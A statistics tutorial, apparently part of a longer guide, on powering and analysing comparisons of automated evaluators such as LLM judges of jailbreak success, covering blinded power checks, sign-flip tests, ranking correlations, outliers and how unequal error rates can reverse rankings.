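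Even the permitted information can hint at which evaluator is ahead if the researcher knows the evaluators well. If one configuration has an absolute difference of 15 points and its responses are in a language that B is known to handle badly, the researcher can easily guess the sign. A script that prints only the decision ("add configurations" or "proceed") is safer than a table of absolute differences.

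### The precedent in clinical trials

Medical statisticians developed this idea because trial organisers have to choose the number of patients before they know how much patients' outcomes vary. Gould and Shih (1992), in *Sample size re-estimation without unblinding for normally distributed outcomes with unknown variance*, proposed estimating the variance partway through a trial without revealing who had received which treatment. Kieser and Friede (2003), in *Simple procedures for blinded sample size adjustment that do not affect the type I error rate*, calculated that the final t-test keeps essentially its intended false-positive rate when organisers adjust the sample size using a simple variance estimate from the pooled patients.

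Regulators accept the practice. The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) allows organisers to change the sample size after an interim check on blinded data if they document and justify the change. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) treats planned changes based on pooled data as having a negligible effect on false positives. It sets much stricter requirements for changes based on a comparison of the treatments.

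Blinding is easier to enforce in a drug trial, where someone outside the research team often holds the treatment codes. A researcher comparing evaluators usually has every verdict and reference label on the same disk, so blinding depends on writing a script that hides which evaluator is ahead and on not looking at the data directly.

### Why the sign-flip test stays valid

Under the null hypothesis of the sign-flip test, the signs of the differences are independent of their sizes. Even when the researcher knows all eight sizes, the signs still behave like eight tosses of a fair coin.

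The sizes in the running example add up to 54. The test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the differences on the losing side add up to 4 or less, which can happen in five ways: no losses, either loss of 2, both losses of 2, or the loss of 4. Either evaluator could win, so 10 of the 256 arrangements give a p-value below 0.05, and the false-positive rate for these sizes is 3.9%. The researcher can work this out before unblinding, along with the smallest mean lead the winner would need to reach that threshold, which is 5.75 points.

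The same reasoning applies to any other set of sizes. If the researcher sees these eight and decides to add a ninth configuration, there will be 512 arrangements, and again at most 5% of them will be significant. The overall risk is an average over all the sets of sizes that could have occurred:

false-positive rate = Σ P(sizes) × P(p ≤ 0.05, given those sizes) ≤ 0.05.

Since every term in the average is at most 5%, the average is too. The researcher can repeat the blind check after each new configuration and use any stopping rule that depends only on the sizes. Stopping when p falls below 0.05 breaks the argument because that rule depends on the signs. It ends the study when the signs happen to agree by chance and extends it otherwise.

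The argument still relies on a symmetric null, so it does not help with a lopsided population. If the researcher notices that the evaluators differ most on one model family and adds more models from that family, the test remains valid under the symmetric null, but the mean now applies to a different population of configurations.

### The procedure, with the running example

1. Before collecting data, write down the unit, the test, the smallest difference that matters, the power required and the maximum number of configurations.
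2. Estimate the spread from the absolute differences.
3. Simulate the planned test on data with no true difference. It should report a difference in no more than about 5% of runs.
4. Plant the difference that matters in the simulated data, and count how often the test detects it.
5. If the power is below the threshold, add configurations or narrow the claim.
6. Restore the signs and run the test once.

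Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 5 points and the threshold is 80% power. To create null data, the researcher gives the eight sizes random signs. On these data, the sign-flip test has the 3.9% false-positive rate found above. To plant a difference, the researcher adds 5 points to every value after assigning the signs, then runs the test again. There are only 256 ways to assign the signs, so the researcher can try them all instead of drawing at random. The test is significant in 54 of them, a power of 21%.

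This power is far below 80%, so the study is not ready to unblind. It is also well below the 44% power of a t-test in this design, partly because the absolute differences already include A's real lead. The root mean square difference is 8.1 points. With a spread that large, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 23 configurations.

If the researcher can't run 23 configurations, they can restrict the claim to the eight they already have. For this fixed panel, the standard error is 1.1 points and the power to detect a 5-point difference is about 99%. The researcher has to narrow the claim before unblinding, because doing so afterwards would amount to choosing the claim that the data support. Raising the smallest difference that matters from 5 points to 12 would also bring power past the threshold, but it would not answer the original question.

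### The blind estimate includes the difference itself

A researcher who cannot see the signs cannot subtract the mean. The average squared difference therefore contains both the variance of d and the square of the true advantage:

expected d² = τ² + σ²/m + Δ².

In the running example, the variance of d is 46. If A's true advantage were 8 points, the expected square of d would be 46 + 64 = 110, and the apparent spread would be about 10.5 points instead of 6.8. The researcher would estimate about 46% power to detect 8 points and conclude that the study needs 16 configurations. The study's real power with its existing eight configurations would be about 81%.

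This is a much smaller problem in clinical trials. Pooling two equal groups of patients adds only a quarter of the squared difference between their means to the variance, so a treatment effect of half a standard deviation raises the variance by 6%. But a study with eight configurations has 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.16 standard deviations, and an advantage that large more than doubles the average square. The blind estimate is therefore least accurate in small studies with a large true difference, where the existing sample may already be sufficient.

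One possible correction is to subtract the square of the difference the researcher is looking for. Subtracting 5² from the observed average of 65.5 leaves 40.5, or a spread of 6.4 points, which is close to the truth. The correction works here because A's lead happens to be 5 points. If the researcher were looking for an 8-point difference, subtracting 8² would leave a variance of 1.5, which is too low to be believable because sampling 200 responses per configuration alone produces a variance of about 10.

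The uncorrected estimate tends to make a study larger than necessary, which wastes work but does not create false positives. A researcher who can't run the extra configurations could instead estimate the spread from an earlier comparison of similar evaluators, or from a few pilot configurations. The researcher can safely look at the signs of the pilot differences, as long as the final test excludes the pilot data.

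### Eight configurations give a rough estimate of spread

A standard deviation estimated from eight normally distributed values has a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate. An estimate of 6.8 points is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation from about 4.5 to nearly 14 points. This uncertainty would remain even if the researcher could subtract the mean.

Estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot makes any pass-or-fail decision about power unreliable. Suppose a researcher uses eight pilot configurations to decide whether a main study with another eight would have 80% power to detect a difference of 8 points. The design passes if the estimated standard deviation is at most 6.9 points. If the true standard deviation is 10 points, the power is only 49%, but the design still passes about 15% of the time. If it is 6 points, the power is 90%, but the design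 fails about 23% of the time.

Inflating the standard deviation estimated from a pilot reduces the risk of approving an underpowered design. With eight pilot configurations, 1.35 times the estimated standard deviation is at least as large as the true one in 80% of pilots. For an estimate of 6.8 points, this means planning for 9.2, which raises the number of configurations needed to detect a 5-point difference from 17 to 29. Many teams could not run that many, so it is better to find out before collecting the data.

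### Simulating the real test

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* has an example of what goes wrong when a researcher trusts a formula instead. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied audits that look for signs that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. An audit scores each question for signs of exposure and compares the average with that of questions known to be clean. To plan the number of questions, they first used the standard normal-curve formula, which in their setting is

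m ≈ (2.49 / (αe))².

Here α is the share of questions the model saw, and e is the gap in average score between seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen questions' scores. The constant corresponds to 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the model saw half the questions and e is 1, the formula gives a sample size of 25 questions.

The sample sizes from this formula failed in all nine set-ups that had passed the study's validity checks. The measured values of e carried over well from the calibration data to new data, so they did not cause the failure. Shihab and colleagues attribute it to applying a large-sample approximation at the small sample sizes the formula prescribed. The actual test was a permutation test whose p-values came in steps of 0.005, and the scores were not close enough to normally distributed. A planner that simulated the actual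 test corrected the sample sizes. It was always conservative, and it gave no recommendation when its pilot results did not carry over.

The same normal formula can give too few configurations when comparing evaluators. If A's true advantage were 14 points, about twice the standard deviation of d, the formula would give a sample size of two, but the sign-flip test needs at least six configurations to return a p-value below 0.05. Simulating the test on two configurations would reveal the mistake, because the test would never report a difference.

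### Null pairs and planted differences

Simulated data are only as good as their assumptions, so some studies also test their methods on real outputs where it is known whether a true difference exists. These tests can use a null pair, which is two sets of results with no true difference, such as two runs of the same system. They can also use a planted difference, which the researcher introduces deliberately.

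Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, used both ideas to study benchmarks that measure how often attacks on AI agents succeed. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same 400 cases with no defence, changing only the hash seed, which affected the order in which the benchmark listed the agent's tools. The verdict differed in 59 cases, and the attack success rates of such pairs of runs differed by up to 5 points. A defence that seemed to lower the success rate by 4.5 points with one seed lowered it by 1.8 with another.

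They then planted a defence effect of 3 points and counted how often two methods detected it. McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that changed in each direction, detected the effect in 29.5% of replicates when applied to single runs of this agent. A randomisation test on the average of six runs per condition, each with a different tool order, detected it in all 2,000 replicates.

Averaging works so well here because the noise comes from the tool order and the 400 cases stay the same. The result applies to a fixed panel of cases. It does not show that six runs are enough to learn whether a defence works on new agents, because the number of agents would matter there.

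A null pair, such as an LLM judge run twice on the same responses, shows how much verdicts change by chance and whether the analysis code finds differences that do not exist. It cannot show how much one evaluator's advantage over another varies between configurations, because a judge's true advantage over itself is 0 in every configuration. A study that estimated this variation from null pairs would greatly overestimate its power. Shuffling the names of A and B within each configuration gives better null data because it keeps the real sizes of the differences.

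A planted difference can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a researcher makes a copy of evaluator A and reverses 7% of its verdicts at random. Reversing a correct verdict adds an error and reversing a wrong one removes an error, so if A is 85% accurate, the copy is about 5 points less accurate. The copy disagrees with A on only 7% of responses and is worse by nearly the same amount in every configuration. The standard error across eight configurations is therefore about 0.7 points, and a t-test detects the planted difference almost every time. The same test has only 44% power to detect a real 5-point difference between A and B. For the planted difference to be realistic, it has to vary between configurations by the estimated τ, and the copy has to disagree with A as often as B does.

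In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) planted differences to find out how informative their own negative results were. Their audit tests for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question with its accuracy on two rewritten versions. The rule they registered for claiming an advantage required two intervals to exclude 0. When they planted a 10-point advantage, the rule flagged it in only 5% to 11% of audits.

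The absence of a flag is therefore very weak evidence against a 10-point advantage. The audit's intervals were more informative. For four of the ten model-benchmark combinations, the upper end was about 5 points or less. In this case, the power check showed that the yes-or-no rule had discarded most of the information in the data.

They also planted contamination in the models themselves by fine-tuning four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An audit that subtracts accuracy on the paraphrases from accuracy on the published wording would therefore detect only about 6 of the 25 points. Planting a difference in the system, rather than just in the scores, tests whether the measurement responds to what the researcher cares about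 as well as testing the statistics.

Opoku and Banahene also include a simple check of the code. They take questions that have never been public, randomly choose one version of each to treat as the original, and calculate the advantage as usual. Averaged over all possible choices, the result must be exactly 0. Shuffling A and B provides the same check in an evaluator comparison. The mean difference, averaged over all 256 arrangements, must be 0, and any other result means that the code treats the two names differently. Passing the check does not show that A and B are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

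### Power gates in recent studies

A power gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that stops a study from going ahead or claiming a result if its power is too low. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, applied one to an experiment on robot control. They wanted to know whether two ways of saving computation interact. From a pilot with 16 robot states, they estimated the standard deviation of the paired results and projected the half-width of the 95% confidence interval at the full sample size:

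half-width = 1.96 × estimated standard deviation / √N.

They had decided to launch the full experiment only if this half-width was smaller than the difference between the outcomes they planned to tell apart. It was not, so they did not launch it and reported the question as inconclusive rather than reporting no effect. They estimated that an answer would require between several hundred and about 2,000 states, though they call this an extrapolation.

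Stopping was the right decision, but the gate is more lenient than it looks, because if the true difference equals the half-width, the interval excludes 0 only about half of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a half-width of at most 70% of the difference, which takes about twice as many states. The pilot also estimates the standard deviation imprecisely. With 16 independent values, the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 1.55 times the estimate.

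Liu and colleagues also argue that the interaction is unresolvable because its estimated size in the pilot, 0.0045, is below the average noise in a single state, 0.0066. This argument is weaker than the gate because averaging over enough states can reveal an effect much smaller than the noise in any one of them, as their own estimate of the required sample size implies. The comparison also uses the estimated effect, so this part of the assessment was not outcome-blind.

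*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (Xiao, 2026), a study of computer-aided design, used much stricter blinding. Xiao trained a language model to complete design programs that begin with a short header listing the part's features, such as "circle" or "thin". The main question was whether a wrong header does more harm than never training with headers. The comparison used 400 programs, three training runs and two header formats, which gave six sets of paired differences.

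Before anyone calculated a direction or a p-value, a script counted the non-zero differences in each set. Xiao checked the structure of its code to confirm that it could not compute a mean, a sign or a test. The protocol had already fixed a threshold of 60 per set. If at least two of the three training runs in either format fell below it, Xiao would report the study as underpowered, and any larger sample would be a separate experiment. Otherwise the sample would stay at 400 whatever the results. The counts ranged from 113 to 126, so the analysis went ahead.

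Fixing both branches in advance is the best feature of this design, because it removes the temptation to enlarge the sample after a disappointing result. The count shows whether a test has enough untied pairs, but it is a weak measure of power because it doesn't show how large or consistent the differences are. With 60 non-zero differences, a sign test reaches 80% power only if about 68% of them go the same way.

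The script also treated the programs as independent when they were not. The model receives only the first 40% of each program, and the 400 programs had only 298 different beginnings, with 41 programs sharing the same one. When Xiao averaged the differences within each shared beginning, five of the six comparisons remained significant and the sixth went from p = 0.011 to p = 0.098. The main conclusion still held under the study's rule, but the blind check could have counted the 298 different beginnings from the start, because finding duplicates reveals nothing about the outcome.

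A later comparison with a control model was only partly blinded. When Xiao fixed the rules, the main model's results on the 400 programs were already known, but the control's did not yet exist. The test compared how much wrong headers harmed each model, so its outcome still depended on the control. But the main model's drop was large enough that a significant result was likely if the control turned out to be unaffected. Xiao discloses this order of events.

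### Adding units after a null result

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) had to use a power gate in a more awkward situation. The study tests whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more references, and whether the increase is greatest for questions whose true sources are obscure. Its registered plan listed 23 model checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training) from six families. Simulations estimated 97.5% power for the question about obscure sources.

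Naboulsi collected only 12 checkpoints from three families, for lack of computing resources, and did not record this change to the registered plan. The test for obscure sources found no significant effect. Naboulsi then reread the plan and noticed that its power figure applied to the original design, not to the study that was run. A new simulation for the 12 checkpoints, using the plan's effect size, gave a power of 73%, below the registered threshold of 80%.

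Before generating any new data, Naboulsi then committed to adding three named checkpoints from the original list, keeping the hypothesis and analysis unchanged, and reporting the result either way. Naboulsi chose the checkpoints based on simulated power, not the estimated effect. With 15 checkpoints, power rose to 83%. The effect was again not significant, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

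The rule did not use the estimate, but Naboulsi states that the decision to write it came after the null result. If the first test had been significant, there would have been much less reason to recheck the power. Extending a study only after a null result gives it a second chance to produce a false positive. In a simple test on normal data, testing at 12 units and again at 15 raises the risk from 5% to about 7% if the researcher claims a finding whenever either test is significant. Both of Naboulsi's tests were null and both were reported, so the extension did not produce a false positive.

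The simulation also depended on counting the units correctly. In an early version, the extra checkpoints raised the power to 91%, but that version counted one base model as two because the registered plan listed it twice. Grouping the checkpoints by the base model they shared lowered the figure to 83%. This estimate is still approximate because it comes from only 200 simulated studies. Its 95% interval runs from 77% to 88%, which includes values below the threshold. Running 5,000 simulations would have narrowed the interval to about one point on either side.

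The 83% also does not apply to the strictest form of the test. Naboulsi corrected for five related hypotheses, and at the strictest threshold this correction can impose, the power was 54% with 12 checkpoints and 69% with 15. No attainable set of checkpoints would have raised it to 80%. A gate that uses the uncorrected 5% level can therefore pass a design that is underpowered for the test used to decide the claim.

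## Comparing evaluators by how well they rank configurations

Many researchers use an evaluator to rank models or attack methods, such as to find out which model is hardest to jailbreak or which attack works best. An evaluator can rank them correctly even if it misjudges many individual responses. For instance, if it inflated every success rate by 7 points, the ranking would not change.

To test an evaluator this way, a researcher calculates each configuration's success rate twice, once from the human labels and once from the evaluator's verdicts, then checks how well the two rankings match. Each configuration counts as one data point, no matter how many responses it has. The table adds success rates to the running example, with configurations sorted by the human rate. These rates are also invented, but they are consistent with the accuracies given earlier.

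| Configuration | Human labels | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.0% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 29.0% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Mean | 33.1% | 32.9% | 40.4% |

Evaluator A is more accurate than B (84.9% against 79.9%), and its mean success rate is almost the same as the human one, but B ranks the configurations better. B overstates the success rate in every configuration, by about 7 points on average, which barely changes their order. A overstates the rate in configurations 3 and 7 and understates it in most of the others, so configuration 7 moves from third-lowest to third-highest.

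### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If x is the human rate and y the evaluator's rate, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line.

Kendall's τ uses only the order. It takes every pair of configurations and checks whether the evaluator and the humans agree on which has the higher success rate:

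τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (number of pairs).

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of configuration pairs that an evaluator puts in the same order as the reference ranking. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, so the two measures give the same information. Eight configurations form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
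| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 24 of 28 (86%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |

### How uncertain a correlation over eight points is

The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the sampling error becomes roughly normal. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the formula, which for a Pearson correlation at the 95% level is

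limits = tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96/√(G − 3)).

For A's correlation of 0.90 over eight configurations, the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98. With the same correlation, it would run from 0.73 to 0.97 over 16 configurations and from 0.80 to 0.95 over 30. The number of responses doesn't appear in the formula. More responses make each point more precise, which may raise the correlation, but the interval is still based on only eight points.

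The interval for Kendall's τ has a similar formula, with a half-width of 1.96 × 0.66/√(G − 4) on the transformed scale. A's τ of 0.71 has an interval from 0.24 to 0.91, so its true pairwise accuracy could be from about 62% to 96%.

The same transformation can be used to calculate the power to detect a nonzero correlation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic scores with human ratings of 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, and reports 80% power for correlations of at least 0.50. The normal approximation gives 81% power at 0.50 for 30 explanations and 73% for 25, so the reported figure is slightly optimistic for the smaller datasets. With eight configurations, the true correlation has to be about 0.85 to reach 80% power. A significant result would show only that the evaluator ranks configurations better than chance.

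The 28 pairs cannot be treated as a sample of 28 because they are not independent. Every configuration appears in seven pairs, so one badly measured configuration can cause errors in several of them. Configuration 7 accounts for three of A's four errors, and without it A would get 20 of 21 pairs right. The order of some pairs also determines the order of others, since an evaluator that ranks configuration 5 above 2, and 2 above 4, has to rank 5 above 4.

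Treating the pairs of configurations as independent can make a p-value much too small. An evaluator that ordered eight configurations at random would get at least 24 of the 28 pairs right about 0.7% of the time. If the pairs were 28 separate coin tosses, the probability would be 0.009%, nearly 80 times smaller.

### Testing the difference between two correlations

B's correlation with the human ranking is higher than A's, but the two come from the same eight configurations and the same human labels. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, address this problem for machine translation, where researchers have long used automatic metrics in place of human raters. They point out that one correlation can differ significantly from 0 while another does not, without any significant difference between the two. They recommend the Williams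 test, which also takes into account how closely the two metrics agree with each other. For evaluators A and B,

t = (r_B − r_A) × √((G − 1)(1 + r_AB)) / √(2K(G − 1)/(G − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_AB)³).

Here r_A and r_B are the evaluators' correlations with the human rates, r̄ is the average of r_A and r_B, r_AB is the correlation between the evaluators, and K = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 r_A r_B r_AB. The researcher compares t to a t distribution with G − 3 degrees of freedom.

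In the running example, r_AB is 0.87, which gives t = 1.65 and a two-sided p-value of 0.16. The data therefore do not establish that B ranks configurations better than A does. If the evaluators had correlated at 0.95, with all else equal, the p-value would have been 0.046. Highly correlated evaluators share most of their chance variation, and the shared part cancels in the comparison, much as it does when A and B judge the same responses.

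Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in a 2012 translation competition. For Spanish to English, about 60% of the pairs of metrics differed significantly, but the share ranged from 3% to 82% for other language pairs. No metric significantly outperformed BLEU, an old and much criticised measure of overlap with a human translation, on every language pair. They warn against ranking metrics by their number of significant wins, because a metric that resembles many of the others gets more powerful tests, and so more wins, without being any better.

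### Resampling configurations, inputs or both

The Fisher formula and the Williams test both assume normally distributed scores. Deutsch and colleagues studied alternatives without this assumption, using metrics that score automatic summaries. Their data form a grid with one row per summarisation system and one column per input document. In a jailbreak study, the rows would be configurations and the columns harmful requests.

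A bootstrap can resample the systems, the inputs or both. Resampling only one treats the other as fixed. To test which interval holds on new data, one study repeatedly split the systems and the inputs in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The table shows the percentage of splits in which it did, for the system-level Pearson correlation of one metric.

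| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% coverage as the ideal and recommend resampling both systems and inputs. That target seems too high, because the correlation in the second half is itself a noisy estimate. If both halves are equally noisy, an interval that contains the true correlation 95% of the time will contain the other half's estimate only about 83% of the time. By the 83% standard, the Fisher interval does well on two of the three datasets, and resampling both systems and inputs produces intervals wider than necessary. Resampling only the inputs gives coverage that is too low by either standard, because it ignores variation between systems.

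Whichever target is right, the intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts shared word pairs, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and from −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. With 16 systems, the metric might misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs.

One study measured power by comparing ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, with a deliberately worse version that used only a random part of each summary, so the better metric was known in advance. On the data with 16 systems, the Williams test and a bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs almost never detected the difference in system-level correlations. A permutation test that randomly swapped the two metrics' scores for individual summaries had the highest power.

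The Williams test did so badly partly because the correlations were modest, at around 0.6. Among 231 pairs of translation metrics with an average correlation of 0.9, it found 81 significant differences. With the correlations shifted down to an average of 0.6, it found only 3. The test is therefore more useful for choosing between two good evaluators than between two mediocre ones.

The permutation test has high power, but it will understate the uncertainty about new systems if one metric suits some systems better than others. The test swaps each summary's scores independently, which ignores whatever the scores from one system have in common, as pooling the 1,600 responses does in the running example. Deutsch and colleagues expect the test's conclusions to hold for new systems as well as new inputs, but their simulation counts how often the tests detect a true difference, so it would not reveal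 extra false positives.

Swapping all of a configuration's scores at once is safer for a claim about new configurations. The same paper also describes this version, which works like the sign-flip test and has the same resolution.

Another option is to calculate a correlation across systems for each input and average the results. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) cites two studies in which this version distinguished between metrics better than the system-level correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) likewise found that grouping scores by input gave the most significant comparisons on most of its datasets.

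This approach suits graded scores better than success-or-failure labels. If all eight configurations fail on a request, the correlation for that request is undefined. The approach also measures how well the evaluator separates better from worse responses to the same request. An evaluator can do this poorly and still rank configurations well, because many of its errors average out.

### Outlying configurations

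A single extreme configuration can produce a high correlation. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores over 22 English-to-German translation systems. Without the two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores were unrelated to quality among the 20 systems that weren't outliers.

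Outliers also hide differences between metrics. With all 22 systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 and a trained metric called ESIM had 0.99. Without the outliers, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.93. Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because BLEU had scored the outlying system too high. Dropping that system would hide a real error, so it is best to report the correlation with and without outliers.

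Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, so that a metric's mistakes cannot affect which systems they remove. They divide each system's distance from the median score by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and treat a system as an outlier if the result is above 2.5. In the running example, configuration 5 has the highest result, 1.9, so it stays in. Removing it would still lower A's correlation from 0.90 to 0.80, because with only eight configurations, even one that is not an outlier can have a large influence.

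A metric's correlation with human scores means very little when it is computed on only four systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 on the top four.

Pooling individual outputs from different systems is similarly misleading. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) reports pooled correlations between 0.30 and 0.53 for four metrics, over about 56,000 outputs from ten systems. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to 0. The pooled correlations mostly reflect how well the metrics separate weak systems from strong ones. Their intervals are very narrow (0.523 to 0.535 for the best metric) because there are so many outputs, even though there are only ten systems.

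### How unequal error rates reverse an order

The success rate that an evaluator reports depends on two error rates as well as on the true success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* writes the relationship as

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the evaluator marks as successes. If each rate is the same for every attack method, and TPR is higher than FPR, the reported success rate rises with the true success rate, so the evaluator ranks the methods in their true order. If either rate differs between methods, the order can reverse.

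The invented example below has two attack methods and two evaluators, P and Q. P's error rates are constant and Q's are not.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| P: TPR and FPR | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| P: reported rate | 38% | 31% |
| P: accuracy | 86% | 87% |
| Q: TPR and FPR | 70% and 5% | 95% and 15% |
| Q: reported rate | 31% | 39% |
| Q: accuracy | 85% | 88% |

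Q scores method 1 at 0.70 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 31% and method 2 at 0.95 × 30% + 0.15 × 70% = 39%, so it ranks method 2 first even though method 1 works better. P ranks them correctly. Both evaluators have an average accuracy of 86.5%, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference. Collecting more responses would not correct Q's ranking and would make it look more certain.

A researcher with human labels for each attack method can estimate both error rates and correct for them:

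true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For Q and method 1, this gives (0.31 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 40%. The correction needs a fair number of labels from every method, because even with 50 labelled successes, an estimated TPR of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study from October 2026, shows how much real evaluators' rankings can differ. It tested eight attack methods, each on three open models with the same 50 requests. One family of methods, which uses low-resource languages, ranked first according to a search for refusal phrases, with a success rate of 96.0%. It ranked last according to a language model following StrongReject's instructions, with a rate of 2.7%. Judging by the published rates, the two evaluators disagreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of attack methods and agreed on 7. The remaining pair could not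 be compared because of a tie.

Unequal error rates are a likely cause. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses for this family only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the search counts them as successes. The third evaluator, a trained classifier, does not fit a simple scale from lenient to strict. It gave that family 62.7% but gave another method 0%, where the StrongReject-style judge gave 37.3%. The study has no independent human labels, so it cannot establish which ranking is closest to the truth, and its team does not claim statistical significance.

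Error rates can also become unequal even when an evaluator treats every response alike. Some attack methods generate many responses per request and count the request as a success if any one of them passes. If the evaluator wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, a method with 50 attempts per request would appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests even if it never succeeded, compared with 1% for a method with one attempt. An evaluator checked on single responses therefore also needs to be checked on whole requests.

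A judge whose error rates are the same for every model can still rank the models wrongly when there are more than two possible verdicts. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that such a judge preserves enough information to recover the models' ranking with two score levels, but not necessarily with three or more. Suppose failures score 0, partial successes 1 and full successes 2. Model X has 50% partial successes and no full ones, for a mean of 0.5. Model Y has 30% full successes and no partial ones, for a mean of 0.6. A judge that scores every partial success as a full one, and makes no other mistakes, gives X a mean of 1.0 and Y a mean of 0.6, which reverses their order.

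### Language models that rank other models

A preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), compared five LLM judges with human votes on 4,000 contests between nine systems. Two judges reached a τ of 0.889, which means they put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Two others reached 0.667, with 6 pairs wrong, and one reached only 0.167, with 15 wrong. By the Fisher formula, the interval for 0.889 runs from 0.68 to 0.96 and the one for 0.667 from 0.22 to 0.88, so nine systems give only a rough idea of which judges rank better.

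The judges' single verdicts agreed with the human votes much less well, with a median kappa of 0.217 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). τ can still be high because random errors, unlike systematic ones, largely cancel over thousands of contests. The study tried to tell the two kinds of error apart by simulating judges that disagreed with humans at random. All five observed values of τ were within the simulated range. This does not show that the real disagreements were random, because nine systems are too few to distinguish random from systematic errors.

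Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than agreement with humans. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the rankings from four LLM judges had an average pairwise τ of 0.913. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. They may well, but four judges that all favoured long or confident answers would also agree closely.

### Power to recover a ranking

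Studies that aim to produce a ranking sometimes define power differently, as the probability of recovering the correct order. This kind of power does increase with more responses, as long as the items being ranked stay the same.

Suppose the human success rates in the running example's table are the true rates, so that configurations 8 and 4 succeed 34% and 38% of the time. With 200 fresh responses from each configuration, a ranking based on perfect labels would still reverse those two about 20% of the time, and it would put all eight in the right order less than 40% of the time. With 800 responses each, the chance of reversing the pair falls to about 5%. An evaluator that disagrees with the human ranking on such a close pair may not be wrong.

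*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planned a listening study around this kind of power. The study compared 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music by asking people which of two played-back transcriptions sounded closer to the original. In the simulations, each participant made 30 comparisons, and a study counted as successful if the overall ranking and the top five were stable and different ways of combining the votes agreed.

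| Participants or judge blocks | Comparisons | Simulated power | 95% interval for the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,800 | 87.0% | 83.0% to 90.7% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92.0% | 89.0% to 95.0% |

A judge block is a set of 30 comparisons by an automated judge. They wanted at least 90% power, so they treated 80 participants as the minimum and recruited 106. The intervals reflect only the number of simulations (300). In an earlier run with 80 simulations, the estimated power for 60 participants was 82.5%.

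These figures give the chance of reliably ranking a fixed panel of 24 systems. This differs from the chance of finding out which automatic evaluator ranks systems best. For that comparison, the sample size is the number of systems, 24, and adding participants does not increase it.

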